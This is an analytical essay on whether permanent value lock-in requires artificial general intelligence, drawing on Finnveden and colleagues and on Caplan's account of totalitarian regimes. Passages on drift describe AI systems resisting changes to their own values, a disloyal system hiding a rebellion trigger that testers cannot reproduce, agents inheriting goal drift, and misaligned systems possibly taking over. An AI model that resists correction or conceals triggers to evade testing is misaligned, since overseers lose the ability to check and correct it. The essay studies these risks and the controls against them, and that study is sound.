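# Whether permanent value lock-in requires artificial general intelligence

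## What value lock-in means, and what "AGI" assumes

Value lock-in is a state in which the values of everyone who holds real power stay fixed for a very long time, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. The values could be those of a religion, a political ideology, one ruler or a machine. Most of the writing on the subject comes from longtermism, a school of moral philosophy that gives great weight to how present choices affect the far future. Longtermists worry about lock-in because moral errors are usually noticed and corrected by later generations, and lock-in would prevent this. If a slave-owning empire had locked in its values, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

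Rulers have long tried to make their order permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and promised in the names he gave his monuments that they would stand forever. After his death, the old cults gradually returned and many of the monuments came down. Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) mention both cases in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human can do, people could do what these rulers could not and build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

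They claim that lock-in would be feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. The whole claim is also conditional on AGI. If lock-in does require AGI, a society that has only lesser systems still has time to prepare. If it doesn't, the danger may begin sooner, with systems that nobody would call AGI.

### Defining lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any serious probability. Human extinction meets this definition. So does a case where independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and nobody can ever again coordinate them all. Neither example has much to do with values, so Finnveden and colleagues add a narrower term, global value lock-in. Before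 it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller part of that range, and any of them is very unlikely to adopt a value outside it for a very long time.

Under this definition, only powerful actors count, so a population that privately detests the official ideology does not undo a lock-in as long as it stays powerless. V′ can also include more than one set of values, so two rival blocs that each kept their own ideology unchanged for ten million years would satisfy the definition, even though no one ruled the world.

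The probabilities are those that an imaginary "hyper-informed observer" would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours develop, while still treating the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. Finnveden and colleagues can therefore say that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable when they are unsure what this observer would predict. Because the probabilities are the observer's, people living under a lock-in might not know that it had happened. There may also be no single moment when it happens, since a group could secure its position for a few decades, then use those decades to secure it for a few centuries, and so on.

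Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for something shorter, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is an order that holds for a billion years, until the civilisation meets aliens. A dynasty of three centuries is too short to count. It is best to call only the first kind "permanent" and to call the second "long-lasting".

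Stability can also be selective. An institution might resist every change except those made by popular vote, or by a few named people. This matters for judging lock-in because much the same mechanisms could preserve a bill of rights or a tyranny.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used a different definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where a civilisation is locked in when key aspects of its future are "almost impossible to change". This is closer to ordinary speech, but it leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. Suppose that a government staffs its ministries with AI officials built to prefer leaving the constitution alone. The officials have the power to amend it but never will. It is unclear whether this constitution is locked in under Ord's definition, but it is under a definition based on probability. Finnveden and colleagues give this kind of case as their reason for not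 following Ord. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish one person's rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of a people who have reflected for ages, remain open to argument and are unlikely to change their minds.

Some definitions are looser. The *Value lock-in* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, agrees with Ord in describing values that nobody can alter any longer. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, the essayist Karnofsky considers who is in power and which religions or ideologies dominate to be locked in if they stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He contrasts this with "dynamism", where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. In a case he places between the two, unchecked military competition might leave the galaxy to whichever beings are the most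 aggressive and hardest-working. No government would have chosen that result, but it would be predictable, and it would count as value lock-in under the stricter definition used by Finnveden and colleagues if only a few sets of values survived.

### Where AGI gets into the definition

None of the definitions so far mentions AI. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could make lock-in possible, though he is far from confident. This is a claim about what could cause lock-in, so someone could accept his definition and still reject the claim.

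The exception is *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021), written a year before the joint paper. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Riedel defines values as locked in when there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time, and calls the lock-in global when it covers all life that originates from Earth. Lock-in therefore requires AGI by definition. A world theocracy that lasted fifty million years with cameras, informers and a few specialised programs would not count, however fixed its doctrine. The definition suits the purpose of the notes, which is to show what would be possible once machines could perform almost all tasks as well as people, but it cannot help determine whether something less than AGI would be enough.

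The definition doesn't seem to have become standard, either. Karnofsky, who drew on the notes, called them informal. Riedel's website now lists them as "old" beneath the joint paper, whose definition does not involve AGI.

A singleton does not require AI either. Bostrom meant the term to be abstract, so a singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce itself. Finnveden and colleagues use a similar concept, a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time, and tries to keep it. Their argument that nobody could overthrow such an institution also requires that it can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals. This part of the argument therefore assumes that the institution has AGI to work for it.

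### Three assumptions in "a single AGI"

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI advanced enough that someone could build a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any individual person. They assume roughly human-level AI rather than superintelligence because they think they understand human-level ability better and because their argument does not seem to need more. Under the cost condition, a machine that could run a power grid, but only at fifty times the wages of the engineers it replaced, would not qualify.

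A footnote then qualifies the word "all". Only tasks relevant to the argument count, and all cognitive tasks together with all economically relevant robotic ones "seem sufficient, but not necessary". The main text adds that "AI that is substantially subhuman in some areas" could be enough for extreme stability, as could the right combination of non-AI technologies. The paper argues that lock-in is feasible given AGI, and does not claim that this settles whether it is feasible without AGI. It also does not claim that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived, since developing AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take additional time.

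People who discuss the argument often speak of "a single AGI", and the phrase runs together assumptions that can fail separately.

One of them is generality, meaning that the same kind of system can do every task. Narrow AI lacks it, being competent in only one task or a small family of tasks. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* gives two examples. AlphaGo played the board game Go well enough to overturn centuries of received wisdom, but could not have recognised a picture of a cat. Libratus played poker against one opponent at a time, and its developers would have had to rework the algorithm before it could play against two. General-purpose models, such as the large language models that power chatbots, fall between these programs and AGI. They can translate, write software and summarise a contract, but may still fall short of a competent person at other work the definition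 covers.

Generality matters to the argument because it lets an institution give any job to a machine, so it never has to depend on a person whose loyalty might fail. With narrow systems, the institution needs one for each job, and something has to coordinate them and handle the work that none of them covers. But narrowness can also help an institution that wants stability. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI that does not act as an agent would probably be useful for this purpose, since its limited scope could make it more predictable to its makers.

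The word "single" can mean one AI system or one controller with a great many systems. Finnveden and colleagues assume a single institution, not a single AI system. They expect AI systems to far outnumber humans, and they suggest that an institution could have many of them judge the same question independently and then take a majority vote. They get a single institution from a separate premise, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and equip it to defend itself.

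If two rival states each had their own AGI, there would therefore be AGI without a common controller. The language models that competing companies sell today also have no common controller. This matters because Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, since a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad. But he sees several ways the competition might end. The first developer of very advanced AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, the great powers might divide up the galaxy and bind themselves not to trespass, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first of these looks like a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues also leave room for stability without a singleton. They assume a singleton-like body to show that stability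 is feasible at least in that case, and they think it plausible that the world's values could settle down without one.

The remaining assumption is that AGI has the physical ability to produce energy and materials as well as human workers do. An institution needs to produce both to outlast its enemies. A chatbot that can write a power station's maintenance manual but can't replace a turbine blade lacks this ability. An institution that relied on it would still need human workers, who could stop working.

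These properties can occur separately. A welding robot in a car factory can do physical work but almost nothing else. A government might own the only AI in the world that matches human thought in every respect, yet have few or no robots. Whether lock-in requires AGI must therefore be asked separately for each property, and the answer may differ between them.

### Who leads, and who intends it

Formation Research, a small organisation that works on the risk of lock-in, sorts the possibilities differently. Its basic definition is much wider than the ones above. A feature of the world is locked in if it stays the same over a long period, within error bounds chosen for each case. The Great Wall of China therefore qualifies, even though some of its bricks have moved. But the organisation focuses on features of human culture whose persistence would be harmful, oppressive or widespread.

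Formation Research sorts lock-ins by who leads them. In a human-only lock-in, people lead without significant help from AI. In an AI-enabled one, people lead with the help of AI, as when a ruler uses it to monitor the whole population. In an AI-led one, an AI system or group of AI systems is in charge. Formation Research's examples of the human-only kind are the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini. These were not lock-ins by the standard of millions of years, and are better evidence that some people have wanted one. It gives no actual cases of the other two kinds, though it describes social media companies' recommendation algorithms as related to the AI-enabled kind.

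This classification groups cases that involve AGI with cases that do not. The AI-enabled group includes both a dictator with good face-recognition software and a dictator whose AGI has discovered how to stop him ageing. They are grouped together only because a human gives the orders in both cases.

Formation Research also distinguishes deliberate lock-ins from accidental ones. The order that Finnveden and colleagues describe is deliberate, since somebody has to choose the values and build the institution. Whether it is AI-enabled or AI-led depends on how much say the founders keep once the AI systems are running.

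## How AGI could make values permanent, step by step

States have lost their founding values when foreign armies invaded, leaders died and were succeeded by people who thought differently, new technology favoured groups with other ideals, or soldiers joined a coup. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution equipped with AGI could avoid all of these threats. It would have to store a description of its values, work out what they imply in unforeseen situations, act on the answers without gradually drifting from those values, and defend itself against disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues treat working out the implications as part of preventing drift, but it is listed separately here because it most clearly calls for general intelligence.

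### Storing the values

Storage begins with a specification of the values, which might be a constitution, a collection of past rulings or the software of an entire mind. Millions of years later, the institution must still be able to read exactly the same specification. Oral traditions and hand-copied books fail at this because each retelling or copy adds new mistakes to the old ones. Computers, by contrast, store everything as 0s and 1s and can restore a damaged copy exactly by comparing it with others.

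Suppose an archive holds three copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1), and each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A computer reads all three and accepts the majority value, so it gets the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. The total probability of a wrong answer is therefore about 0.0003. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which has a probability of about 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times less likely.

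Damage also builds up over time, so the archive needs repairs as well as copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. Over a billion years, a single copy would flip three or four times on average, and the data would turn into noise. Now suppose a computer compares the copies once a day and resets any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up almost 900,000 errors in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 34,000.

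Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying. The noisy-channel coding theorem, a basic result in information theory, implies that the chance of error in a long enough message can be made as small as anyone likes with only a small constant multiple of extra storage. An institution that stores a mind must also run it, and hardware can make mistakes while it computes. The simplest remedy is to split the computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues cite work going back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1952, which found that the redundancy needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion therefore only doubles the redundancy needed.

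All these methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits the computer destroys every copy inside at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Large accidents are rare and easy to notice, so it would usually have time to replace the lost copies before the next one. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out the stored values. Formation Research agrees, but adds that nobody has worked explicitly on this property of digital minds since, so its agreement is not an independent test. Such a test is hardly necessary, though, because the claim depends on well-established engineering.

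None of this requires AI. Ordinary programs can compare copies, people already make the replacement hardware, and technicians can swap out old drives and keep the power on. It doesn't require a single controller either, since two rival states could each maintain an archive of their own values. Error correction also preserves the founders' mistakes along with everything else, and it doesn't settle any question they left open, however long the archive lasts.

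### Applying the values to new cases

The institution has to apply the stored specification to new situations in a way that is true to the original values. Written texts are a poor guide for this. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors still influence the world but didn't record enough of their thinking for anyone to determine what they would have said about dilemmas created by new technology. Readers have to decide for themselves, and they disagree. The accepted reading of a text can change completely over the centuries even if its wording stays the same.

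The proposed solution is to store minds. One way would be whole-brain emulation, which does not yet exist but would run a detailed copy of a particular human brain as software. An institution with such copies of its founders could ask them about hard cases. Without emulation, it could train an AI system to understand the founders' values, let it discuss a wide range of hard cases with them, and give it extensive data about them for predicting their opinions. It would then store the system. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask for a judgment. The copy would have had no experiences since it was stored, so nothing would have changed its values.

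But the fresh judge also knows nothing about the current world. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and thousands of years later most citizens are software and can copy themselves. To decide whether each copy gets a vote, the judge must learn a lot about the society, and what it learns might change its values or merely inform them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that something has gone wrong. The informed judge might want something that plainly contradicts the original values. It might reach a conclusion that a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, confidently recognises as breaking a rule it never wanted broken. Or its verdict might depend on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

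Given these signs, the institution can have less informed copies question more informed ones, and it can brief many copies in different ways and have them compare their conclusions. These checks can fail, because a summary that leaves out a crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible. The institution would therefore need strict rules about what counts as a fair summary, or would have to overrule the informed judge only in extreme cases. Some sets of values would also conflict however good the judge was. For example, an institution might want to keep power, obey its population and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these three goals.

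The need to judge unforeseen cases is the best reason to think that lock-in requires general intelligence. Designers can build a narrow system for the kinds of question they expect, but they can't predict what this judge will face. The next case might concern medicine, property in space or a form of life that doesn't exist yet, so the judge needs to understand almost any subject. It doesn't need robots, since it only has to think. If hard cases are rare, it also doesn't need to be cheap, so a slow and expensive system might be good enough even if it failed the cost condition in the definition of AGI.

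A single interpreter is helpful but not essential. If every part of a large institution interpreted the values for itself, the parts might gradually come to disagree and clash. Finnveden and colleagues therefore lean towards a central interpreter when the values are complex, with the other systems checking that they understand its rulings and are motivated to follow them. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, but the institution could reduce the risk by having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

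People are general reasoners too, and constitutional courts already apply old texts to new cases. But judges die, and their replacements have somewhat different views. An AGI judge, or an exact copy of it, could hear every case.

#### Stopping the new cases instead

Finnveden and colleagues also describe how an institution could rely less on judgment by facing fewer new cases. The mildest approach is to settle a difficult dilemma by choosing an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it isn't the best. If an argument or piece of information reliably causes trouble, the institution can design weak AI systems to recognise it and keep everyone else from encountering it again. A more extreme institution would stop philosophy altogether. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would be allowed to find the incoherence. The most extreme option is to halt technological progress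 and all other social change, so that the institution never faces a dilemma it hasn't already considered.

Whether lock-in needs AGI depends a great deal on how far judgment can be avoided. A village where nothing ever changes needs little more than a list of rules, and a frozen civilisation might get by with a long list and a few simple programs. But it is hard to replace judgment with rules and simple programs. A filter for dangerous arguments has to recognise them in forms its designers never saw. New technology often raises philosophical questions, so it would be hard to stop philosophy while letting engineering continue. Even if people created no new situations, nature would, through unfamiliar diseases and changes in the climate.

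Someone also has to enforce the halt everywhere. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated, but after an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government decided to rearm, presumably because it feared well-equipped foreigners. Finnveden and colleagues use this case to show how outsiders can upset a stable society. It also suggests that stagnation can replace judgment only where nobody outside is still making progress. An institution that chose to stagnate would therefore depend less on its judges and more on its police and armed forces.

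An institution could let its members keep thinking about ethics. Finnveden and colleagues accept that all such institutions might eventually reach similar conclusions, for example if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. If so, an institution couldn't lock in just any set of values while continuing to investigate them. To keep values that investigation would overturn, it would have to refuse to look into some questions.

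### Acting on the values without drift

Once it has a verdict, the institution must turn it into laws, budgets, repairs and arrests. It can currently delegate this work only to people, who have their own ambitions and eventually die. It is uncertain how much death matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If so, the loyalty of generals and others who carry out orders seems to be a larger problem than the ruler's mortality.

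*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that supporters' permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure if they were AI systems. Designers might give an AI system one goal, whereas nearly all humans also want things like status and survival. They could test its loyalty in thousands of simulated crises, and might even be able to inspect its reasoning directly. But the paper also suggests that advances in neuroscience or psychology might let religious believers alter their own minds to make it much harder to lose their faith. If this worked, similar methods could perhaps make human staff more loyal without AGI doing their jobs.

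All of the advantages of AI staff depend on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version. The AI systems need only be about as capable as humans. They can be slower and more expensive than unaligned systems, because a dominant institution can ban its competitors. Their values can also differ slightly from the founders', since a ruler may prefer one imperfect handover to a machine over endless imperfect handovers between generations. Finnveden and colleagues expect this version to be solvable with enough time and money. But they warn that if people deploy AGI widely before solving it, misaligned systems may take over, leaving no chance to build the institution they describe.

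#### Where drift might come from

An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay that way. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a correctly running program can still change as it learns. If the system keeps its goals in a separate file and never edits it, learning new facts need not affect them. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. If an AGI's values are similar, learning might occasionally shift them. Even a separate file might not keep the system's behavior the same if the goals in it used concepts whose meaning changed. For instance, a system whose goal mentioned "persons" could act differently after revising its idea of what a person is.

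*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes almost the opposite view, that permanently locked-in values would be the default. An AI system that optimises for its present values has a reason to resist any change to them, because it would then stop pursuing those values. This is a good argument that the system would resist changes it can predict. The argument is weaker for a slow shift in how the system understands its own goals, since it might not recognise this as a change until its judgment had already shifted.

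#### Ways to prevent it

Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out drift in individual systems, so they describe how an institution could stay on course even if some of its systems drifted. The simplest method is to reset the systems. One that does short tasks can return to a thoroughly tested state after each task, so it has little time to change and testers only have to check how it responds to short inputs.

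Some work takes too long for frequent resets. A researcher may need months to understand a problem, and each reset would erase that understanding. The institution can then assign copies of the same system as supervisors, who must approve each new insight or design. The supervisors spend much less time on the subject, so they are less exposed to whatever might corrupt the researcher. They may not be able to tell whether every decision is the best one, but they should be able to stop a catastrophic one.

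The institution can also keep testing its systems as they learn. It might teach a new fact to a few copies and check whether their goals have changed before teaching it to the rest. Testers at least as capable as the system could notice and remove any clue that it was in a simulation. But they cannot simulate every situation. For example, a disloyal system might plan to rebel only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Checking the factors is easy, but finding them may be practically impossible, in which case the testers could not produce the trigger in advance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever it receives such an unprecedented input, or using transparency tools to find the plan before the system acts on it.

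How well such tools would work is uncertain. With a lot of effort, a team at OpenAI came to understand a small part of one neural network in detail. Finnveden and colleagues make a rough calculation using figures they describe as made up. If a human-level AI could understand 50,000 of a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in 50 days, they estimate that having it analyse all its own parameters would cost within a couple of orders of magnitude of its training cost. This would be expensive, but a rich institution that cared enough about stability might pay for it.

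Finally, majority votes among many systems correct independent errors, as they do in storage, but not shared ones. If five judges each have an independent 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If all five have learned the same bad argument from the same book, the vote makes no difference. Tests or less exposed supervisors have to catch drift that has a common cause.

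#### Evidence from current systems

Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with limited human help, already show drift of both kinds. They are a weak guide to what AGI would do over millions of years, but they show which precautions suit which failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, with some runs exceeding 20 million tokens (roughly, fragments of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up. Resets and parallel copies are good at handling failures like these, which occur in only some runs.

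In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models were good at keeping to this goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. This is a problem for resets, because a fresh copy is only safe if its briefing is safe. An institution that let experienced systems write the briefings could pass their drift on to every new judge. To prevent this, it would have to keep independent records or have several systems prepare separate accounts.

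According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch and correct in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A supervisor that blocks only catastrophic actions could therefore approve every step of the drift. To detect it, the supervisor would need to compare the system's current goals with a fixed reference, which is what the repeated tests and transparency tools are for.

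#### What this job requires

These methods don't require generality, because engineers can also reset, test and supervise narrow programs. The advantage of a general system is that it covers every task and leaves the institution only one design to align and test. The institution also needs an agreed original version to check the others against, so it needs some central authority over its own systems, though not over the whole world. It needs robots only for physical tasks.

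### Surviving disasters and rivals

A loyal institution can still be destroyed from outside. To prevent this, it has to use its resources and its knowledge of threats to survive and to remain militarily and economically dominant.

Natural disasters are the easier threat to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding both outcomes for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better. Biological diseases could not infect it. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. The main natural limit would then be the sun, which scientists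 expect to make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. An institution that wanted to last longer would have to move to other solar systems.

Defending against people is more demanding. Rebellions usually succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside. If aligned AI systems do all the essential work, including producing energy and materials, then the population can't bring down the institution by refusing to cooperate. It would have to attack. Finnveden and colleagues think that the institution would need to control access to three things:

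- military capabilities, whether for attacking the institution or for resisting it
- ways to leave its territory, since people who settled elsewhere in space could build a rival civilisation
- possibly certain ideas, if some arguments could corrupt its AI systems or some technologies could threaten its position

They doubt that controlling ideas would be necessary. Authoritarian governments censor because their supporters might change their minds, but stably aligned supporters wouldn't. On military threats, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because an attack might bring down a sufficiently centralised world when it couldn't bring down a more divided one.

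To show that enough surveillance is possible, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI system as capable as a person watches every human at all times. They report that in 2022, renting eight A100 chips, then a standard choice for AI, cost about $10 per hour. Together the chips could do between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, a rate the researchers considered probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. There were also only enough chips to run a few million such watchers.

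The estimate is out of date and was only a starting point. Finnveden and colleagues expected the cost to become manageable because the price of computation had been falling by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and AGI might make it fall faster while also making society much richer. After a sixfold fall, the watchers would still cost more than the entire world produced in 2022, while a 300-fold fall would bring their cost down to a little over 2% of that output. Constant human-level surveillance is therefore affordable only if computation becomes much cheaper, the world becomes much richer, or both.

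But the institution probably wouldn't need so much. It could concentrate on the few people able to build dangerous weapons or spacecraft, and regimes already watch large populations with much less capable technology. Finnveden and colleagues also say that perfectly aligned AGI might not have to do all the essential work. Systems under limited supervision could do some of it, as could redundant services that were unlikely to fail at the same time.

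Of the four jobs, defence most clearly needs a dominant controller, at least as Finnveden and colleagues describe it. It also needs physical labour, from either robots or human workers who remain loyal for as long as the lock-in lasts. General intelligence helps mainly by replacing the human workers and by providing watchers that can recognise unfamiliar threats.

### How confident the argument is, and what follows from it

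Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift, including how values would be interpreted in new situations. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. This uncertainty limits confidence in the whole argument, because even an institution that preserved information perfectly and could resist any disruption would not lock in its founders' values if its own values changed.

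Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an institution could preserve its values for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could stagnate completely for that long, and stagnation makes changes in values much easier to avoid. Lasting for trillions of years would require travel to other stars, and therefore more technology, which would bring more new situations. Over such periods, the institution might also meet aliens as powerful as itself, which Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects to happen in roughly a billion years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider it a fairly robust claim that the probability of this being feasible is at least 20%.

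Even if all these judgments are right, they show only that AGI would be sufficient for long-lasting lock-in, and other things might be too. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by the research organisation Forethought, lists institutions enforced by AGI as one of several possible causes of very persistent effects on the future. The others include a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the ability of people to modify themselves in lasting ways. AGI might bring any of these about sooner, but none of them involves AGI by definition.

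To show that lock-in requires AGI, it is enough to find one essential job that nothing less than AGI can do, and the obvious candidate is interpreting values in new cases. Showing the opposite would take a substitute for every essential job, and the substitutes would have to work together. For example, a regime might avoid the need for a general judge by freezing society, but it would then have to detect and suppress innovation all over the world. Using human police would again make it dependent on people who grow old and change their minds, while using narrow AI would require enough different systems to cover the work, and someone to maintain them.

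## Narrow AI in the hands of a ruling group

Narrow AI could replace some of the human police a regime would otherwise need. A government could use one system to recognise faces, another to delete forbidden posts, and others to sort citizens' files or steer armed drones, while people set the goals. Such a government wouldn't need a machine that understood its founders' values, because its leaders would interpret those values themselves. But the government's values could then change if its leaders changed their minds or were replaced.

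### Why past regimes fell

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how long such leaders could stay in power. He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human behaviour, usually through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. He excludes ordinary authoritarian governments, which have historically been quite durable.

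The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental. There are few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. But he thinks most of the evidence suggests these regimes could have lasted much longer.

Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so with more modest aims he could probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their regimes softened only after they died. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people, freed most of the slave labourers and let some critics publish. His colleagues eventually removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. But as the leadership aged, the party struggled to find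 a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to take over, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His reforms began moderately but grew rapidly, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had taken power and begun moving towards a market economy. China was still a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer considers it totalitarian.

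Caplan gives popular revolt almost no role in this account. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

He thinks the leaders lost their commitment mainly because freer countries existed. People there were obviously richer and happier, and high officials were the most likely to see this. A regime could protect its officials from such comparisons by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then be unable to borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

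### Technologies that could keep insiders loyal

Caplan thinks better surveillance is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, even with a device like the two-way television in George Orwell's *1984*, through which the police can watch anyone at home. Many people fear something close to this from AI. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population in fear without any such device, by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to the regime was people inside the party who had secretly stopped believing, and Caplan doubts that better surveillance would do much to expose them.

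Caplan is more worried about technologies that could solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might reveal secret sceptics before they gained power, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A regime might use genetic tests to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the party, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. If scientists could stop ageing, a leader might never need a successor. None of these technologies is AGI, and he doesn't present any of them as AI. He admits that the effects of future technology are hard to predict, since fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance.

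Caplan wrote before modern machine learning, and he may have been too quick to dismiss surveillance of the party itself. A program might infer an official's doubts from years of messages, purchases and travel, even if no human reader could. But it would make mistakes. Suppose 100 of a party's 10,000 senior officials secretly doubt its ideology, and the program catches 90% of the doubters but wrongly flags 5% of the believers. It would flag 90 doubters and 495 believers. A ruthless party could dismiss all 585, only about 6% of its officials, but ten doubters would remain, and one of them might later become leader. The program would also have to learn from known doubters, who had failed to hide their views. Officials who found out what it looked for could avoid giving themselves away.

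Better detection of disloyalty might not have saved the Soviet Union. Caplan argues that its leaders could have prevented the collapse by considering only hard-liners for the top job, and that they failed to do so because holding power wasn't their top priority. A program that measured loyalty would have helped them only if they had wanted to act on its results. The people in charge of such a program can also change what it looks for if they change their minds.

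### How many supporters a ruler needs

Every ruler needs people to read reports, make arrests and, if a crowd won't go home, fire on it. These people can refuse, and a ruler may fall if enough of them do so at once. This gives the public some protection even under a dictator, because soldiers and police officers come from the same population and may have friends in the crowd.

Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 officers to control a capital city, and software for identifying protest organisers lets 1,000 do the same work. The ruler can keep the most loyal tenth and pay each of them ten times as much from the same budget, and has fewer officers to watch for disloyalty. In government offices, programs could search tax records or screen travel permits in place of clerks who might have warned a suspect or lost a file on purpose.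 In the army, drones that find and attack targets without a human pilot could fire on a crowd that conscripts would have spared.

Each of these programs has a single job, so none of them needs general intelligence. Narrow AI can greatly reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, but it can't eliminate them, because people still have to do the jobs these programs can't. Police can use face recognition to identify who was in a square, but someone still has to decide whether those people were conspiring. A censorship program that has learned a list of forbidden slogans will miss a new euphemism until a person notices it. Autonomous weapons need people to choose their enemies, and for now they also need people to load and repair them.

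Replacing most of a ruler's officers with software would better protect the ruler against a broad mutiny, but leave them more exposed to betrayal by a few well-placed people. If 10,000 officers control the capital, a dozen who refuse to work make little difference. If 100 engineers run the software that replaced most of those officers, a dozen of them might be able to switch it off. Anyone planning a coup would also have fewer people to win over.

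In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems could be easier to keep loyal than human supporters. This matters most if AI can take over the work of generals and ministers, which requires something close to AGI. A ruler who relies on a program that only reads number plates still depends on the loyalty of the people who act on its output.

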